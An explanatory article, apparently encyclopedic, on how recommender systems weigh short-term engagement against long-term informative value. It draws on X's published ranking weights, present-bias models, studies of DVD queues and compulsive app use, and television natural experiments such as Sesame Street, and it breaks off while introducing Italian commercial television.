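# Short-term entertainment and long-term informative content in the objectives of recommender systems

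## How recommenders choose content and over what period they are judged

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a user, usually without a search query. Recommender systems fill social network feeds, queue up the next video or song, arrange the front pages of news apps and choose which products an online shop displays first. They grew out of the collaborative filtering systems of the 1990s, which suggested items that people with similar tastes had liked. Search alone is not enough because people cannot type a query about a news event they have not yet heard of, as Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) point out in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*.

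Every recommender system needs an objective, which is a quantity that people choose and the software tries to maximize. Most operators have chosen a forecast of how the user will react within seconds or minutes. This suits a comic clip, which benefits the user while it plays. It is less suitable for an explanation of how pensions work, because the benefit may come decades later and part of it may go to people who never saw the explanation.

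### One recommendation, step by step

X, formerly Twitter, is a convenient example because it has released much of the code behind its For You feed, in 2023 and several times since.

Moderation removes posts that break the platform's rules before the recommender personalizes anything. Catalogues on the largest platforms run to hundreds of millions of items, too many for a single ranking model to evaluate for each request. *Agentic AI* (2026) gives this as the reason for candidate selection, a first pass that takes little compute and errs on the side of including too much. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) found that the company's 2025 code gathers about 1,700 posts per visit, partly from accounts the user follows and partly from strangers whose posts resemble what the user has reacted to before. Filters then discard posts that are more than 48 hours old, that the user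 has already seen, or that come from accounts the user has blocked.

Each surviving post now gets a ranking score, the number that decides its place in the feed. A model looks at the user's history and predicts how likely this particular user is to do various things with this particular post. In its own description of the code, X (2026) lists fifteen of them, among them liking, replying, reposting, lingering, following the author, muting the author and reporting the post. The software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

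$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i \, P(\text{action}_i)$$

In August 2026 X published the weights it was using. *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that a like counted 0.5, a repost 1, a reply 5, and copying the post's link to send elsewhere 20. Unwelcome reactions carry negative weights. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian trade-press report on the same release, gives −234 for a report to the moderators. The following example calculates the sum for two posts, a comic clip and an explanation of mortgage interest, using X's weights and invented probabilities and leaving out the other actions.

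| Action | Weight | Clip: probability | Clip: adds | Explanation: probability | Explanation: adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.050 | 0.04 | 0.020 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.01 | 0.050 | 0.01 | 0.050 |
| Copy link | 20 | 0.004 | 0.080 | 0.003 | 0.060 |
| Report | −234 | 0.0001 | −0.023 | 0.00002 | −0.005 |
| Score | | | 0.157 | | 0.125 |

The clip wins. (The weight of −234 looks as if one complaint could cancel 468 likes, and some readers of the code took it that way until X added a note. The weight multiplies a probability, and the average probability of a report is more than a thousand times lower than that of a like.)

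The order can still change because X multiplies the score of a post by 0.75 if the user does not follow the account it came from. If the user followed the account that posted the explanation but not the one that posted the clip, the clip's score would fall to 0.117 and the explanation would go first. X also lowers the scores of further posts by an author who already appears in the feed, and a last step reorders posts so that neighbouring ones are less alike. This step takes the whole list into account, whereas the ranking score is calculated for each post separately. *From Generation to Consumption* (2025) describes a common design that goes further, in which one component drafts several complete lists and another picks the list with the highest estimated value.

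Two quite different jobs meet in the ranking score. Predicting that a user has a 4% chance of liking a post is forecasting, and the user's behaviour will show whether the forecast was any good. Deciding that a reply is worth ten likes is a judgment by the platform, as Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, observe, and no amount of data on replies will show whether it was right. X has changed its mind on exactly this point. Under the weights of 2023 a reply counted 13.5, or 27 likes. Such revisions are routine, since platforms tweak their ranking formulas frequently, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*

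All fifteen actions on X's list happen while the post is on the screen or shortly afterwards, and none measures what the reader still knows a month later. Facebook's ranking comes a little closer to doing so. Meta, its owner, describes more than 100 prediction models. One estimates how likely a user is to find a linked news article informative, and another how likely they are to find a post worth their time. Meta does not include either in the group it describes as most frequently used, and both predict the user's opinion of the item rather than any lasting benefit.

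### What platforms measure, and why engagement dominates

Companies use different terms for these measurements. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) sets out a usable vocabulary. The paper followed a day-long workshop with 18 participants, including people from seven large platforms.

They define engagement as an action a user takes on an item, such as a click, a like, a comment, or time spent watching. Retention describes the user rather than an item. It measures whether people actively choose to come back, for instance by counting how many use the service on a given day or in a given month. A quality score describes an item regardless of who is viewing it, on a scale where one direction is clearly better, as with scores for spam or informativeness. The score may come from paid raters, a classifier trained on their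 labels, or a fixed rule.

An item-level survey is about one item ("Is this post worth your time?"), while a user-level survey is about the service as a whole or the person's attitudes or experiences. Users can also give instructions, such as blocking an account or asking for less of something, which Cunningham and colleagues call controls. They do not count a like as a control, even though it affects later recommendations, because other users can see it and people often press the button for those users' benefit.

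Stray and colleagues define engagement as the behaviours that someone *thinks* correlate with value to the user, the platform or another party. A platform that ranks by engagement is therefore relying on a guess about value, which can be wrong. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) calls the assumption that behaviour shows what people want useful but imperfect.

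Platforms rely heavily on behavioural data mostly because of how machine learning works. A model learns to predict an outcome from many past cases in which the outcome is known. Every time a feed displays a post, the user either likes it or does not, and within seconds the platform has another case to learn from at no extra cost. This happens for every user and every item displayed, whereas surveys reach a small fraction of users, who will answer only so many questions, and human raters cost money. Stray and colleagues put the advantage of behavioural data at many orders of magnitude. For a benefit that arrives in five years, there are almost no cases to learn from, because the platform would have to wait five years, observe the user's life outside the app, and work out which of many thousands of items produced the benefit.

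Financial incentives also favor engagement. The large Chinese short-video platform in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) earns its revenue from app usage, so total engagement is its central business metric. Revenue depends less directly on engagement in other businesses, such as subscription services, which rely on renewals and so prioritize retention.

Engagement is not just a convenient measure but a better guide to what benefits users than it sounds. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix, describes the correlation between engagement and long-term retention as well known, and adds that higher retention should reflect greater benefit to the consumer. People don't usually keep using a service for years if they get nothing from it. Cunningham and colleagues found strong evidence that users stay longer and return more when a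 feed ranks posts by predicted engagement than when it shows the newest first.

Early systems often ranked items by the probability of a click, which rewarded headlines that promised more than the article delivered. *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) describes how companies including Yahoo and Facebook responded by measuring how long a reader stayed on the page before returning. This was an improvement, and it extended the period measured from the first second to the first few minutes.

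### Four levels of objectives

"The platform maximises engagement" can mean several things, because a company has objectives at several levels at once. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four.

| Level | What people use it for | Typical measurements | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company or team goal | Judging the business, or a whole team | Daily users, revenue, share of views going to rule-breaking content | Ongoing |
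| Holdout goal | Judging a team's accumulated changes against a group of users who did not receive them | Change in daily users, views, quality | 6 to 12 months |
| Launch test | Deciding whether to release one change | Change in clicks, views, quality | 1 to 2 weeks |
| Ranking score | Ordering items for one user | Predicted click, predicted quality | One visit |

Decisions become more frequent towards the bottom of the table. A company rarely revises its overall goals. It runs a launch test on each proposed change before releasing it to the public, and the ranking score orders hundreds or thousands of candidates every time someone opens the app.

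*GoalRank* (2025) reports a test of a new ranking model at a short-video platform with over half a billion daily users, where the ranking stage receives 120 candidate videos and shows six. The platform randomly divided its users into eight groups of tens of millions each, and gave some groups the old system, some the new one and some a mixture. The tests ran for at least 14 days and used standard business measurements, namely time in the app, average continuous viewing, number of views and some rates of other behaviour. With groups of that size, two weeks is ample time to detect a tiny change in viewing time, but short for detecting effects that build up slowly. Stray and colleagues note that users may take three to six months to adapt fully to a change in a recommender, which is long after the launch decision.

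A holdout experiment can detect effects that a launch test missed, but it measures the combined impact of everything a team released over half a year or more. A disappointing result therefore comes late and does not by itself show which change caused it.

Platforms that rely on fast measurements may still have long-term aims. Meta states that its models together serve the goal of making Facebook valuable to people in the long term and not just in the moment. A company could keep its fast measurements and weight them to reward the quick reactions that bring people back next year. Cunningham and colleagues report that platforms often want to do this but that there is no agreed method. Experiments give trustworthy answers, but each set of weights needs a large and long one, so a platform can try only a few combinations. Records of ordinary use are plentiful, but people who comment a lot differ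 from people who don't in ways the records do not show, and the resulting bias is hard to remove.

Retention measures whether people keep using a service, not whether it improves their lives. Someone who learns to repair a bicycle from three videos, repairs it and stops watching bicycle videos has had the full benefit. Retention figures may not show that benefit at all, or may show it as a small loss.

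### The problem in three claims

In a 2022 paper, Stray and colleagues, a group of researchers from universities, civil society and companies including Meta, Google and Spotify, write that giving users entertaining content "may satisfy their short term needs," while more informative content may have longer-term benefits. They add that having informed users may also be a value for society, and that individual values often work on a shorter timescale than societal ones. These three claims could be true or false independently of one another. The researchers cite no evidence for them in the passage, and they qualify the first two with "may."

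One claim is that entertaining content gives people what they need in the short term. An operator who ranks by engagement also assumes that clicks and viewing time show when this has happened. If people often watch things they do not enjoy, ranking by engagement fails even at providing short-term entertainment, the task for which it seems best suited.

Informative content is content whose main benefit is knowledge or skill that a person can use later. Favoring it over entertainment also assumes that this later benefit will arrive, which it might not. People forget most of what they scroll past, and an item can look educational while teaching nothing. A recommender that gives up some of its users' enjoyment now for knowledge they forget within days makes them worse off.

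The remaining claim is that content can benefit people other than the user. If a neighbour's understanding of vaccines or of a local election is good for the whole town, a survey of that neighbour would miss part of the benefit, however carefully they answered. Stray and colleagues tie these wider benefits to the long term. The two often go together, but a flood warning helps the whole street by the evening, and learning a language benefits mostly the learner, over several decades.

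Stray and colleagues include entertainment in their list of values. They count it as a contributor to well-being, especially as a short-term emotional experience, and note that researchers often regard the pursuit of pleasure as a basic human drive. A nurse who laughs at dog videos for twenty minutes after a night shift has benefited, whether or not the videos have any later effect. If a recommender shows a lecture on tax law instead and the nurse closes the app, the nurse is neither entertained nor informed. Recommenders also don't always have to choose between the two, since a good documentary can both entertain and inform.

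## Checking whether engagement shows what users want

A person who watches cookery videos every evening probably enjoys them, and ranking by engagement serves that person well. But people also stay up until two in the morning using an app they meant to close at eleven, and a recommender system that learns from behaviour will count those three hours as a success. How much this matters depends on how often people choose things they would have decided against beforehand, and on how much those choices harm them.

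### Present bias

Economists explain many such choices by present bias, which means giving extra weight to whatever happens now. The usual formula goes back to papers by David Laibson in 1997 and by Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin in 1999. If an activity brings a benefit $u_0$ at once and further benefits $u_1, u_2, \ldots$ in later periods, a present-biased person values it at

$$u_0 + \beta \sum_{t \ge 1} \delta^t u_t$$

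The factor δ represents ordinary impatience, which reduces the value of a benefit a little more for each period of waiting. The factor β, which is between 0 and 1, reduces the value of everything in the future by the same proportion, whether it is due next week or in thirty years.

Suppose β is 0.5 and, for simplicity, δ is 1. A documentary is worth 2 while it plays and 5 later, and an action film is worth 5 while it plays and nothing later.

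| | Worth now | Worth later | Value when choosing for tonight | Value when choosing for next week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 2 | 5 | 2 + 0.5 × 5 = 4.5 | 0.5 × (2 + 5) = 3.5 |
| Action film | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 |

The user picks the action film for tonight but the documentary for next week, because both films are then in the future and β halves all of their benefits. Ordinary impatience cannot cause this switch, since delaying both films by a week shrinks their values by the same factor and doesn't change their order.

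A recommender that learns from viewing has data only on choices for tonight. The viewer would choose the action film every evening, so more data would make the recommender's predictions more precise without correcting for the viewer's bias. The harm is limited, though, because the viewer still gets 5 from the action film, compared with 7 in total from the documentary. If β were above 0.6, the viewer would choose the documentary even for tonight, so a mild bias changes only decisions between options of similar value.

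John writes in *When Commitment Fails* that models of present bias imply that people put off activities that are unpleasant at first and rewarding later, such as going to the gym, and overdo activities where the pleasure comes first. People who know this about themselves should be willing to pay to have the tempting option removed. Researchers can therefore look for present bias by comparing the choices people make in advance with those they make on the spot, or by offering people a way to restrict their own choices and seeing whether they take it.

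### Highbrow films and DVD queues

Postal DVD rental left unusually good records of what people planned to watch, because customers had to pick films days before they could see them. *Highbrow Films Gather Dust* (Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman, 2009) used data on 4,474 customers and 101,545 rentals between March and June 2006 from Quickflix, then the second-largest online DVD rental company in Australia. All of these customers had the company's most popular plan, which let them keep three films at home for as long as they liked for a flat monthly fee. Each customer kept an ordered list of films, and whenever they returned one, the company posted the next available title on the list. The list shows what people wanted to watch in the future, and the order in which they returned films gives a fair idea of what they felt like watching once the films were at home.

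To score how much people feel they should watch a film rather than want to watch it, the researchers paid 145 American volunteers to rate 60 films each on two seven-point scales, "should" for long-term value and "want" for short-term value. They subtracted the "want" rating from the "should" rating. Using the 500 rated films that were in the Quickflix database, they estimated how the score depends on genre, age and other listed features, then used that estimate to score all 17,258 films. *Kokoda Frontline*, an Oscar-winning 1942 documentary about fighting in Papua New Guinea, had the highest score, and *The Story of Ricky*, a violent science-fiction horror film, had the lowest. The "should" and "want" ratings were only weakly opposed, with a correlation of −0.22, so raters did not think a film had to be less entertaining to have long-term value.

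Customers kept the worthier films slightly longer. The same customer kept a film 2% longer if it scored one standard deviation higher on the scale, or about six hours longer on an average loan of 12 days. Even between *Kokoda Frontline* and *Alien vs. Predator*, one of the lowest-scoring films in the library, the predicted difference was only a day and a half.

To study the order of viewing, Milkman and colleagues examined 11,964 pairs of films that a customer had rented one after the other. Customers returned most pairs in the order they had rented them, but they reversed the order for 13.3% of pairs when the first film was the worthier one, compared with 11.3% when the second was. In separate estimates for each customer, 55% kept worthier films longer, compared with the roughly half expected by chance.

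These effects are small, though probably somewhat underestimated. The score is based on listed features that explain 44% of the variation in the raters' averages, and it is the same for every customer, even though people differ in which films feel like homework. Some customers had also finished the first film before the second arrived, so they could not reverse the order. The estimates for individual customers were at least twice as large on average, but they overrepresent people who rent a lot. At that higher figure, a difference of one standard deviation adds a little over half a day to the loan.

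Customers might also have kept a documentary on the shelf for reasons other than present bias. They might like such films more and lend them to friends, but then the worthier films should have been more popular, and they were slightly less popular. They might also sensibly keep a serious film at hand for the rare evening when they are in the mood for one. Milkman and colleagues argued that a sensible habit would not fade with practice, and this one did. By their estimates, a customer one standard deviation above average in past rentals showed an effect of about 1.3% instead of 2.1%. Experienced customers rented about as many serious films as before but got round to watching them sooner. The researchers also asked 121 people with experience of renting DVDs why they had returned such a pair out of order. About 65% answered that the lighter film had been more appealing when they chose, and 31%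 that they were saving the other one for the right mood, so the saving explanation remains plausible for a sizeable minority.

The DVD results are somewhat reassuring for an operator, since ranking these films by what people watched first would have pushed documentaries down only a little, much less than the example with β = 0.5 might suggest. But the results may not apply to feeds. Quickflix customers were choosing among films they had picked themselves, and a film takes up the evening, whereas someone scrolling a feed chooses every minute or every few seconds from items the software has picked.

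### Long sessions with little benefit

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, built a model for that situation. They compare the platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and wonders whether to refill it. The guest may love chips, or may be hoping someone will take the bowl away. In the model, the platform aims only to benefit its users, but it can observe only how long they stay.

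The user looks at one item after another and has two sides, a reflective one whose judgment defines the benefit and an impulsive one that reacts to whatever is on the screen. Four quantities describe the situation:

- $v$ is the average benefit of an item while the user still has a use for more.
- $W$ is what the user could have got from doing something else in the same time.
- $q$ is the probability, after each item, that the user still has a use for more. Kleinberg and colleagues call it span.
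- $p$ is the probability that an item makes the user go on to the next one automatically. They call it moreishness, after the British word for food that is hard to stop eating.

A session has two phases. During the first, the user is still getting something out of the items. The probability that this phase lasts exactly $n$ items is $q^{n-1}(1-q)$, so its average length is $1/(1-q)$ items. Each item is worth $v$ to the user, minus $W$ for lost time, so the phase is worth $(v-W)/(1-q)$ on average.

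Then the user has had enough, but can leave only when an item fails to trigger the impulse to continue. The probability of watching exactly $k$ unwanted items is $p^k(1-p)$, which gives an average of $p/(1-p)$. These items bring nothing and each still costs $W$. Adding the phases gives the expected length of a session,

$$E[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

and its expected benefit,

$$E[S] = \max\left(\frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p},\; 0\right)$$

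The zero is there because users decide with their reflective side whether to open the app at all. They know roughly how visits turn out and stay away if visits do more harm than good, in which case session length is zero too.

Suppose $W = 1$ and $v = 1.5$. A user with $q = 0.9$ and $p = 0.8$ wants 10 items on average and watches 4 more out of impulse, for a total of 14. The benefit is 0.5 × 10 − 4 = 1. A user with $q = 13/14$ and $p = 0$ also watches 14 items on average but wants all of them, so the benefit is 0.5 × 14 = 7. The second user benefits seven times as much from sessions of the same average length.

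Things get worse when the platform starts experimenting. Suppose it keeps $q$ at 0.9 and tries out content that is more and more moreish.

| Moreishness $p$ | Items per session | Benefit per session |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 14.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

Each test up to 0.83 looks like an improvement because sessions get longer, but each additional item takes away one unit of benefit. Just above 0.83, a visit stops being worthwhile and the user quits. Kleinberg and colleagues use this to explain why some people spend hours a day on an app and then delete their accounts. They also prove that when only moreishness varies, the setting with the longest sessions gives the user zero benefit.

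Moreish content is often more enjoyable too, so driving $p$ down to zero would also be a mistake. Suppose the benefit per item rises with moreishness, as $v = 1.5 + 0.4p$. As $p$ goes from 0 to 0.5, the user's benefit from a session rises from 5 to 6 and the session grows from 10 items to 11. Beyond that point, sessions keep getting longer but the benefit falls, reaching zero at about 18.6 items. A platform that sees only session length cannot tell when the benefit has started to fall.

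Engagement can be misleading even when nobody has trouble stopping. Suppose a two-part repair tutorial has $q = 0.5$ and $v = 4$, and a rambling series on the same subject has $q = 0.9$ and $v = 1.3$, both with $p = 0$. On average, people watch 2 parts of the tutorial for a benefit of 6, and 10 parts of the series for a benefit of 3. An operator who maximizes viewing will promote the series, because it takes longer to give people what they came for. This may be the more important of the two faults for informative content, since good explanations are often short.

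Under some conditions engagement is a fair guide, and Kleinberg and colleagues state them precisely. If $p$ never exceeds some cap $a$, and the benefit per item always lies within $b$ of a typical value $v_0$, then choosing the content with the longest sessions costs the user at most

$$2b\,T^* + \frac{a(v_0+b)}{1-a}$$

compared with the best available content, where $T^*$ is the session length under that best content. With $a = 0.05$, $b = 0.05$, $v_0 = 1.5$ and $T^* = 10$, the loss is at most about 1.1 out of a benefit of roughly 5. Nearly all of it comes from the first term. Even small differences in quality add up over a long session.

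An operator who doesn't know $p$ can look for signs of it. Kleinberg and colleagues propose adding a suggested break to the feed. People who still want more will carry on, while those continuing on impulse get a chance to leave, so a break that ends many sessions points to moreish content. Autoplay removes a chance to stop, so if switching it on raises viewing of celebrity gossip far more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish. The operator could also ask people how long they had meant to stay and compare their answers with how long they stayed.

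The model assumes that users never change, so watching today creates no habit for tomorrow, and that content late in a session is on average the same as at the start. Most importantly, it leaves out benefits that appear years later unless the user can already foresee them. Suppose each lesson in a personal finance course feels worth 0.9 and saves the learner a further 0.8 ten years later. With $W = 1$ and $q = 0.9$, ten lessons would be worth 7 overall. A user who notices only the 0.9 expects to lose 1 and never opens the course. The platform would then record a session length of zero, which would look like evidence that nobody wants the course.

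Harms can be just as slow to appear, in which case session length won't reveal them. Barwick, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Digital Distractions with Peer Influence*, studied app use among university students in China and followed them into their first jobs. They estimate that extending China's three-hour weekly limit on gaming by minors to college students would raise initial wages by 0.9%. Heavy users spent less time in study halls, missed more classes and slept less.

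### What else the user could be doing

A recommender that works out what benefits people most and recommends it can still fail, because people may not watch it. *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) gives an example. One author ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*, which runs to nearly four hours, as their first DVD from Netflix and returned it unwatched after four months. They eventually saw it on a 15-hour flight, where there was little else to do.

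In their model, every item has an enrichment value, which is what the user really wants from it, and a temptation value, which is its immediate pull. People choose by a weighted average of the two, with weights that differ between users. They can also always choose one alternative outside the app. The example below uses invented values and puts a weight of 0.25 on enrichment and 0.75 on temptation.

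| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lecture | 8 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Popular science show | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |
| Cat video | 2 | 8 | 6.5 |
| Outside the app: online gambling | 0 | 6 | 4.5 |
| Outside the app: revising for an exam | 9 | 1 | 3.0 |

If the alternative is gambling, recommending the lecture achieves nothing, because the user gambles anyway. Recommending the science show brings 5, because the user prefers it to gambling. Adding the cat video lowers this to 2, because the user then picks the cat video, which does less good. An additional recommendation can therefore do harm, which could never happen if people always chose what was best for them.

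If the student would otherwise revise, every item in the table makes them worse off, so the app helps most by recommending nothing. The operator usually doesn't know what the alternative is. Anwar and colleagues prove that the best policy is then to always recommend the item with the highest expected enrichment, including what the user will get from the alternative if they turn the item down. If gambling and revising are equally likely, the expected enrichment is 5 for the science show, 4.5 for an empty screen, 4 for the lecture and 2 for the cat video.

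In simulations with 1,000 artificial users, this rule did better than ranking by clicks, ratings, enrichment or temptation alone. When the platform's items were on average better for people than the alternatives, ranking by clicks did better than ranking by enrichment because it kept people away from something worse. The simulated users behave exactly as the theory assumes, so the result shows that the rule works if the theory is right. Another test used real film ratings from the MovieLens website, but the researchers had to generate the clicks themselves. They note that the model suits feeds less well than services like YouTube and Netflix, where people choose what to watch, because seeing an item in a feed is nearly the same as consuming it.

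It is also unclear in practice what people do with the time they save. In *From Distraction to Dedication*, Aksoy, Lusher and Carrell (2025) tested an app that rewards students at a large public university for leaving their phones alone in class. Focus and attendance improved, but the students who used the app spent less time studying outside class, and their grades improved too little to distinguish from chance.

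### How much use goes beyond what people intended

*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) describes the best-known measurement, a 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American adults, and what has changed since. Participants installed an app that recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. A random group also got a tool for setting daily time limits. A new limit took effect only the next day, so people were choosing for tomorrow, and in the present-bias formula immediate pleasure has no advantage in such choices.

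The tool was optional, and 89% of those who got it used it. Their app use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, they were willing to pay $4.20 to keep the tool for three more weeks. Someone who always followed their plans would have no reason to pay for it.

In another part of the experiment, Allcott and colleagues paid people $2.50 for every hour by which they cut their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day. Six weeks after the payments stopped, it was still 12 minutes a day lower than in the control group, which suggests that use is partly habitual and that using an app less today makes it easier to use it less next month. In their original paper on the experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song write that people seemed to take little account of this effect and were only partly aware of their difficulties with self-control.

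They then fitted an economic model to both sets of results and concluded that self-control problems, made worse by habit, account for 31% of social media use, or an average of 48 minutes a day. This estimates how much use would fall if people had no self-control problems, and it is about twice the reduction participants achieved with limits they set themselves. The excess use varied widely. It was under 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and over 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% had said beforehand that they did not want to change how much they used their phones.

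The researchers recruited participants through Facebook advertisements in the first months of the pandemic and guided them through setting their limits. This guidance probably made the limits more effective. Weighting the sample to resemble the American population raises the estimate. The experiment also predates the spread of short-video feeds, and several newer studies have looked for stronger effects there.

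*Just One More Clip* (Bao, 2025) analysed how people paid to watch a drama on their phones, a series of 80 one-minute episodes on an American platform. Viewers unlock episodes with tokens, which cost less per episode in larger packs. Someone who plans to watch the whole series should buy a large pack, so a person who buys a small one probably means to stop soon. Judging by their purchases, paying viewers planned to watch for 28 minutes on average but watched for 51. They spent $5.51 more than they needed to.

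A careful customer might buy a small pack to find out whether the series is any good. That reason is much weaker at episode 50 than at episode 3, but Bao found that people who bought the smallest packs between episodes 40 and 70 still systematically overpaid.

The 82% excess in Bao's data is a share of planned viewing time, while the 31% for social media is a share of actual use. As a share of actual use, the 23 unplanned minutes in Bao's data come to 45%. That is still much higher than 31%, and these viewers had paid for a series designed to be hard to stop watching.

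Bao's explanation is based on the length of the item. He estimated that a temptation lasts 6.6 minutes on average, and has since revised this to 11.2 minutes, according to the newer abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Short Videos, Big Self-Control Problems* (2026). A viewer of one-minute episodes has to decide again while still tempted, and each new episode renews the temptation. When a viewer chooses a two-hour film, most of it will play after the temptation has passed. If this is right, it may partly explain why the DVD study found so little.

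Estimates in dollars vary much more widely. Allcott and colleagues put the loss from self-control problems at about $20 billion a year for all American social media users. Bao's 2025 version estimates $10.2 billion a month for TikTok alone, which is about six times as much over a year. That calculation applies the temptation measured among buyers of one drama series to people who scroll for free, so it would be unwise to rely on it.

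### The case for trusting people who return

A defender of engagement can accept all of this and still argue that people who stay with a service for years are benefiting from it, as the Netflix research described earlier suggests. Allcott and colleagues similarly note that people can use a product more than they would like and still value it highly. Estimates of what individual platforms are worth to American users run from $50 billion to more than $300 billion a year, far above their estimate of the loss. Most participants in the 2020 experiment felt that their smartphone made their life better, while 19% felt it made their life worse. When the researchers got people to cut down, concentration improved, but there was no clear change in happiness or life satisfaction. One might have expected a larger benefit if the hour they gave up had been pure waste.

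Kleinberg and colleagues' model supports part of this reply. Its users return only if a visit is worth at least as much as the alternative, so returning rules out a net loss but doesn't show how large the gain is. At $p = 0.83$ in the table above, users keep returning for a benefit of 0.1, although the same platform could have given them 5.

Counting how many people return is more informative, because people differ in what else they could be doing. With $q = 0.9$ and $v = 1.5$, a visit is worthwhile at $p = 0.5$ for anyone whose alternative is worth up to 1.36 per item, but at $p = 0.8$ the limit is 1.07. As $p$ rises, people with good alternatives therefore leave first, while those who remain have longer sessions. An operator who tracks only session length would see sessions lengthen and miss the warning sign that fewer people are visiting.

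This works only if people judge their own visits correctly. The DVD customers got better with experience, which is a reason to trust long-standing users, but participants in the phone experiment kept underestimating how much they would use their apps. People may also stay for reasons unrelated to the content. Allcott and colleagues cite research by Bursztyn and colleagues on users who would prefer that a platform didn't exist but stay on it because everyone they know is there. These users are indistinguishable from satisfied ones in a count of daily visitors.

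Allcott and colleagues propose a way to distinguish two kinds of features that both increase the time people spend in an app today. Some are entertaining enough that people would willingly give themselves more time with them in future, while others make people want to restrict their future use. The difference appears only when people decide in advance how much to use the app. An operator could test a new feature by offering time limits to everyone in a launch test and checking whether the people who received the feature set tighter limits than those who did not.

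## Checking whether informative content brings lasting benefits

The invented personal finance course was worth taking because each lesson, by assumption, would save the learner something ten years later. A real course brings lasting benefits only if people watch it, learn from it, remember what they learned and get a chance to use it.

To check whether informative content brings lasting benefits, researchers look for natural experiments, where something unrelated to people's own choices decides who gets access. Comparing people who watch a lot of informative content with people who watch little would not settle the question, because the two groups differ in other ways. Parents who switch on an educational programme, for example, may also read to their children. Some of the best natural experiments come from television, because hills, distance and old receivers kept programmes out of some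 homes, and the children of that time are now old enough for researchers to see how they turned out.

### Children and television

*Sesame Street* first aired in the United States in November 1969. Its makers designed it to prepare disadvantaged children for school, and it taught letters and numbers with characters such as Big Bird and the Count. It was an immediate hit, but about a third of Americans could not watch it. More than half of the stations that carried it used ultra-high frequency (UHF) channels, whose signals don't travel as far as VHF signals. Only 54% of households with a television had a set that could receive UHF.

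Kearney and Levine (2016) used these gaps in reception in *Early Childhood Education by MOOC*. They regard *Sesame Street* as the first MOOC, or massive open online course. They estimated the share of households in each county that could receive the programme from the type of channel and the transmitter's distance, height and power. They compared children who were below school age in 1969 with those who had already started school and were too old to benefit much. If the programme helped, the younger children should have done better relative to the older ones, and their advantage should have been larger where reception was good.

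The 1980 census shows this. By then the younger group were in their early and middle teens, and about 20% of the whole sample were behind the normal grade for their age. A 30-percentage-point increase in coverage, the difference between a county with weak reception and one with strong reception, raised the share of children at the right grade by 3.2 points, so 16% fewer children had fallen behind. Boys gained more than girls, and children in poorer areas gained more than others. The size of the gain depends somewhat on the method, since a simpler comparison that doesn't allow for separate trends in each state gives 1.5 to 2 points.

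A small randomized trial from the programme's early years supports the result. The Educational Testing Service gave randomly chosen low-income families in two cities cable television or a UHF converter and encouraged their children to watch. The children's scores on a vocabulary test rose by 0.36 standard deviations relative to the comparison group, roughly a year's worth of learning. Some of this gain may have come from the encouragement, which conveyed to families that school skills matter. Mares and Pan (2013) combined studies of *Sesame Street* and found learning effects across different research methods and in both richer and poorer countries.

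The benefits are much harder to see in adulthood. In the 1990 census, Kearney and Levine found no sign that the programme had changed how many people finished high school or went to college. In the 2000 census, when the same people were in their thirties or had just turned 40, strong reception was associated with an employment rate about one percentage point higher and wages about 0.9% higher, though the wage estimate was of borderline statistical significance. The 2019 published version of the paper, *Early Childhood Education by Television*, describes the long-term estimates as "generally imprecise".

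A wage gain of 0.9% sounds disappointing for a programme that taught a year's worth of vocabulary, but it is close to what one should expect. Earlier research suggests that a reading score one standard deviation higher goes with wages about 6% higher. Since the trial raised scores by 0.36 standard deviations and strong reception gave access to another 30% of households, the predicted gain in average wages is

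$$0.30 \times 0.36 \times 6\% \approx 0.65\%$$

An effect this small is hard to distinguish from zero even with census data, so the results neither confirm nor rule out a benefit in adulthood. Even a small benefit could be well worth having because *Sesame Street* cost so little. Officials in the Nixon administration put its cost at 65 cents per child, compared with more than $1,000 for Head Start, the federal preschool programme, although Head Start also provided medical and dental care.

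The study's main weakness is that Kearney and Levine did not know which children watched *Sesame Street*, only which ones probably could. They also had to guess where people had lived in 1969 from where they lived at each census, and wrong guesses would make the effect look smaller than it was. Even if the estimate is right, it may not apply to children today. In 1970 only 9% of American three-year-olds and 19% of four-year-olds went to preschool, so for many children the alternative to the programme was a cartoon or nothing educational. In the American Economic Association's *Learning from Sesame Street* (2019), an interview about the study, Kearney says it is highly doubtful that any single show could have such a large effect now. The Heckman Equation's *Lessons from Sesame Street* adds that the study measured the value of access to the programme, not its value compared with a good preschool.

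Italian children in the 1980s experienced nearly the reverse, a sudden increase in entertainment on television. Silvio Berlusconi, a businessman who later became prime minister, built the commercial network Mediaset out of local stations. About half of the population could receive a good signal in 1985, and nearly everyone could by the end of 1990. Light entertainment filled 63% of Mediaset's airtime and films another 27%, and the network had no news programmes until 1991. The public broadcaster, RAI, gave 34% of its time to news and 22% to educational programmes.

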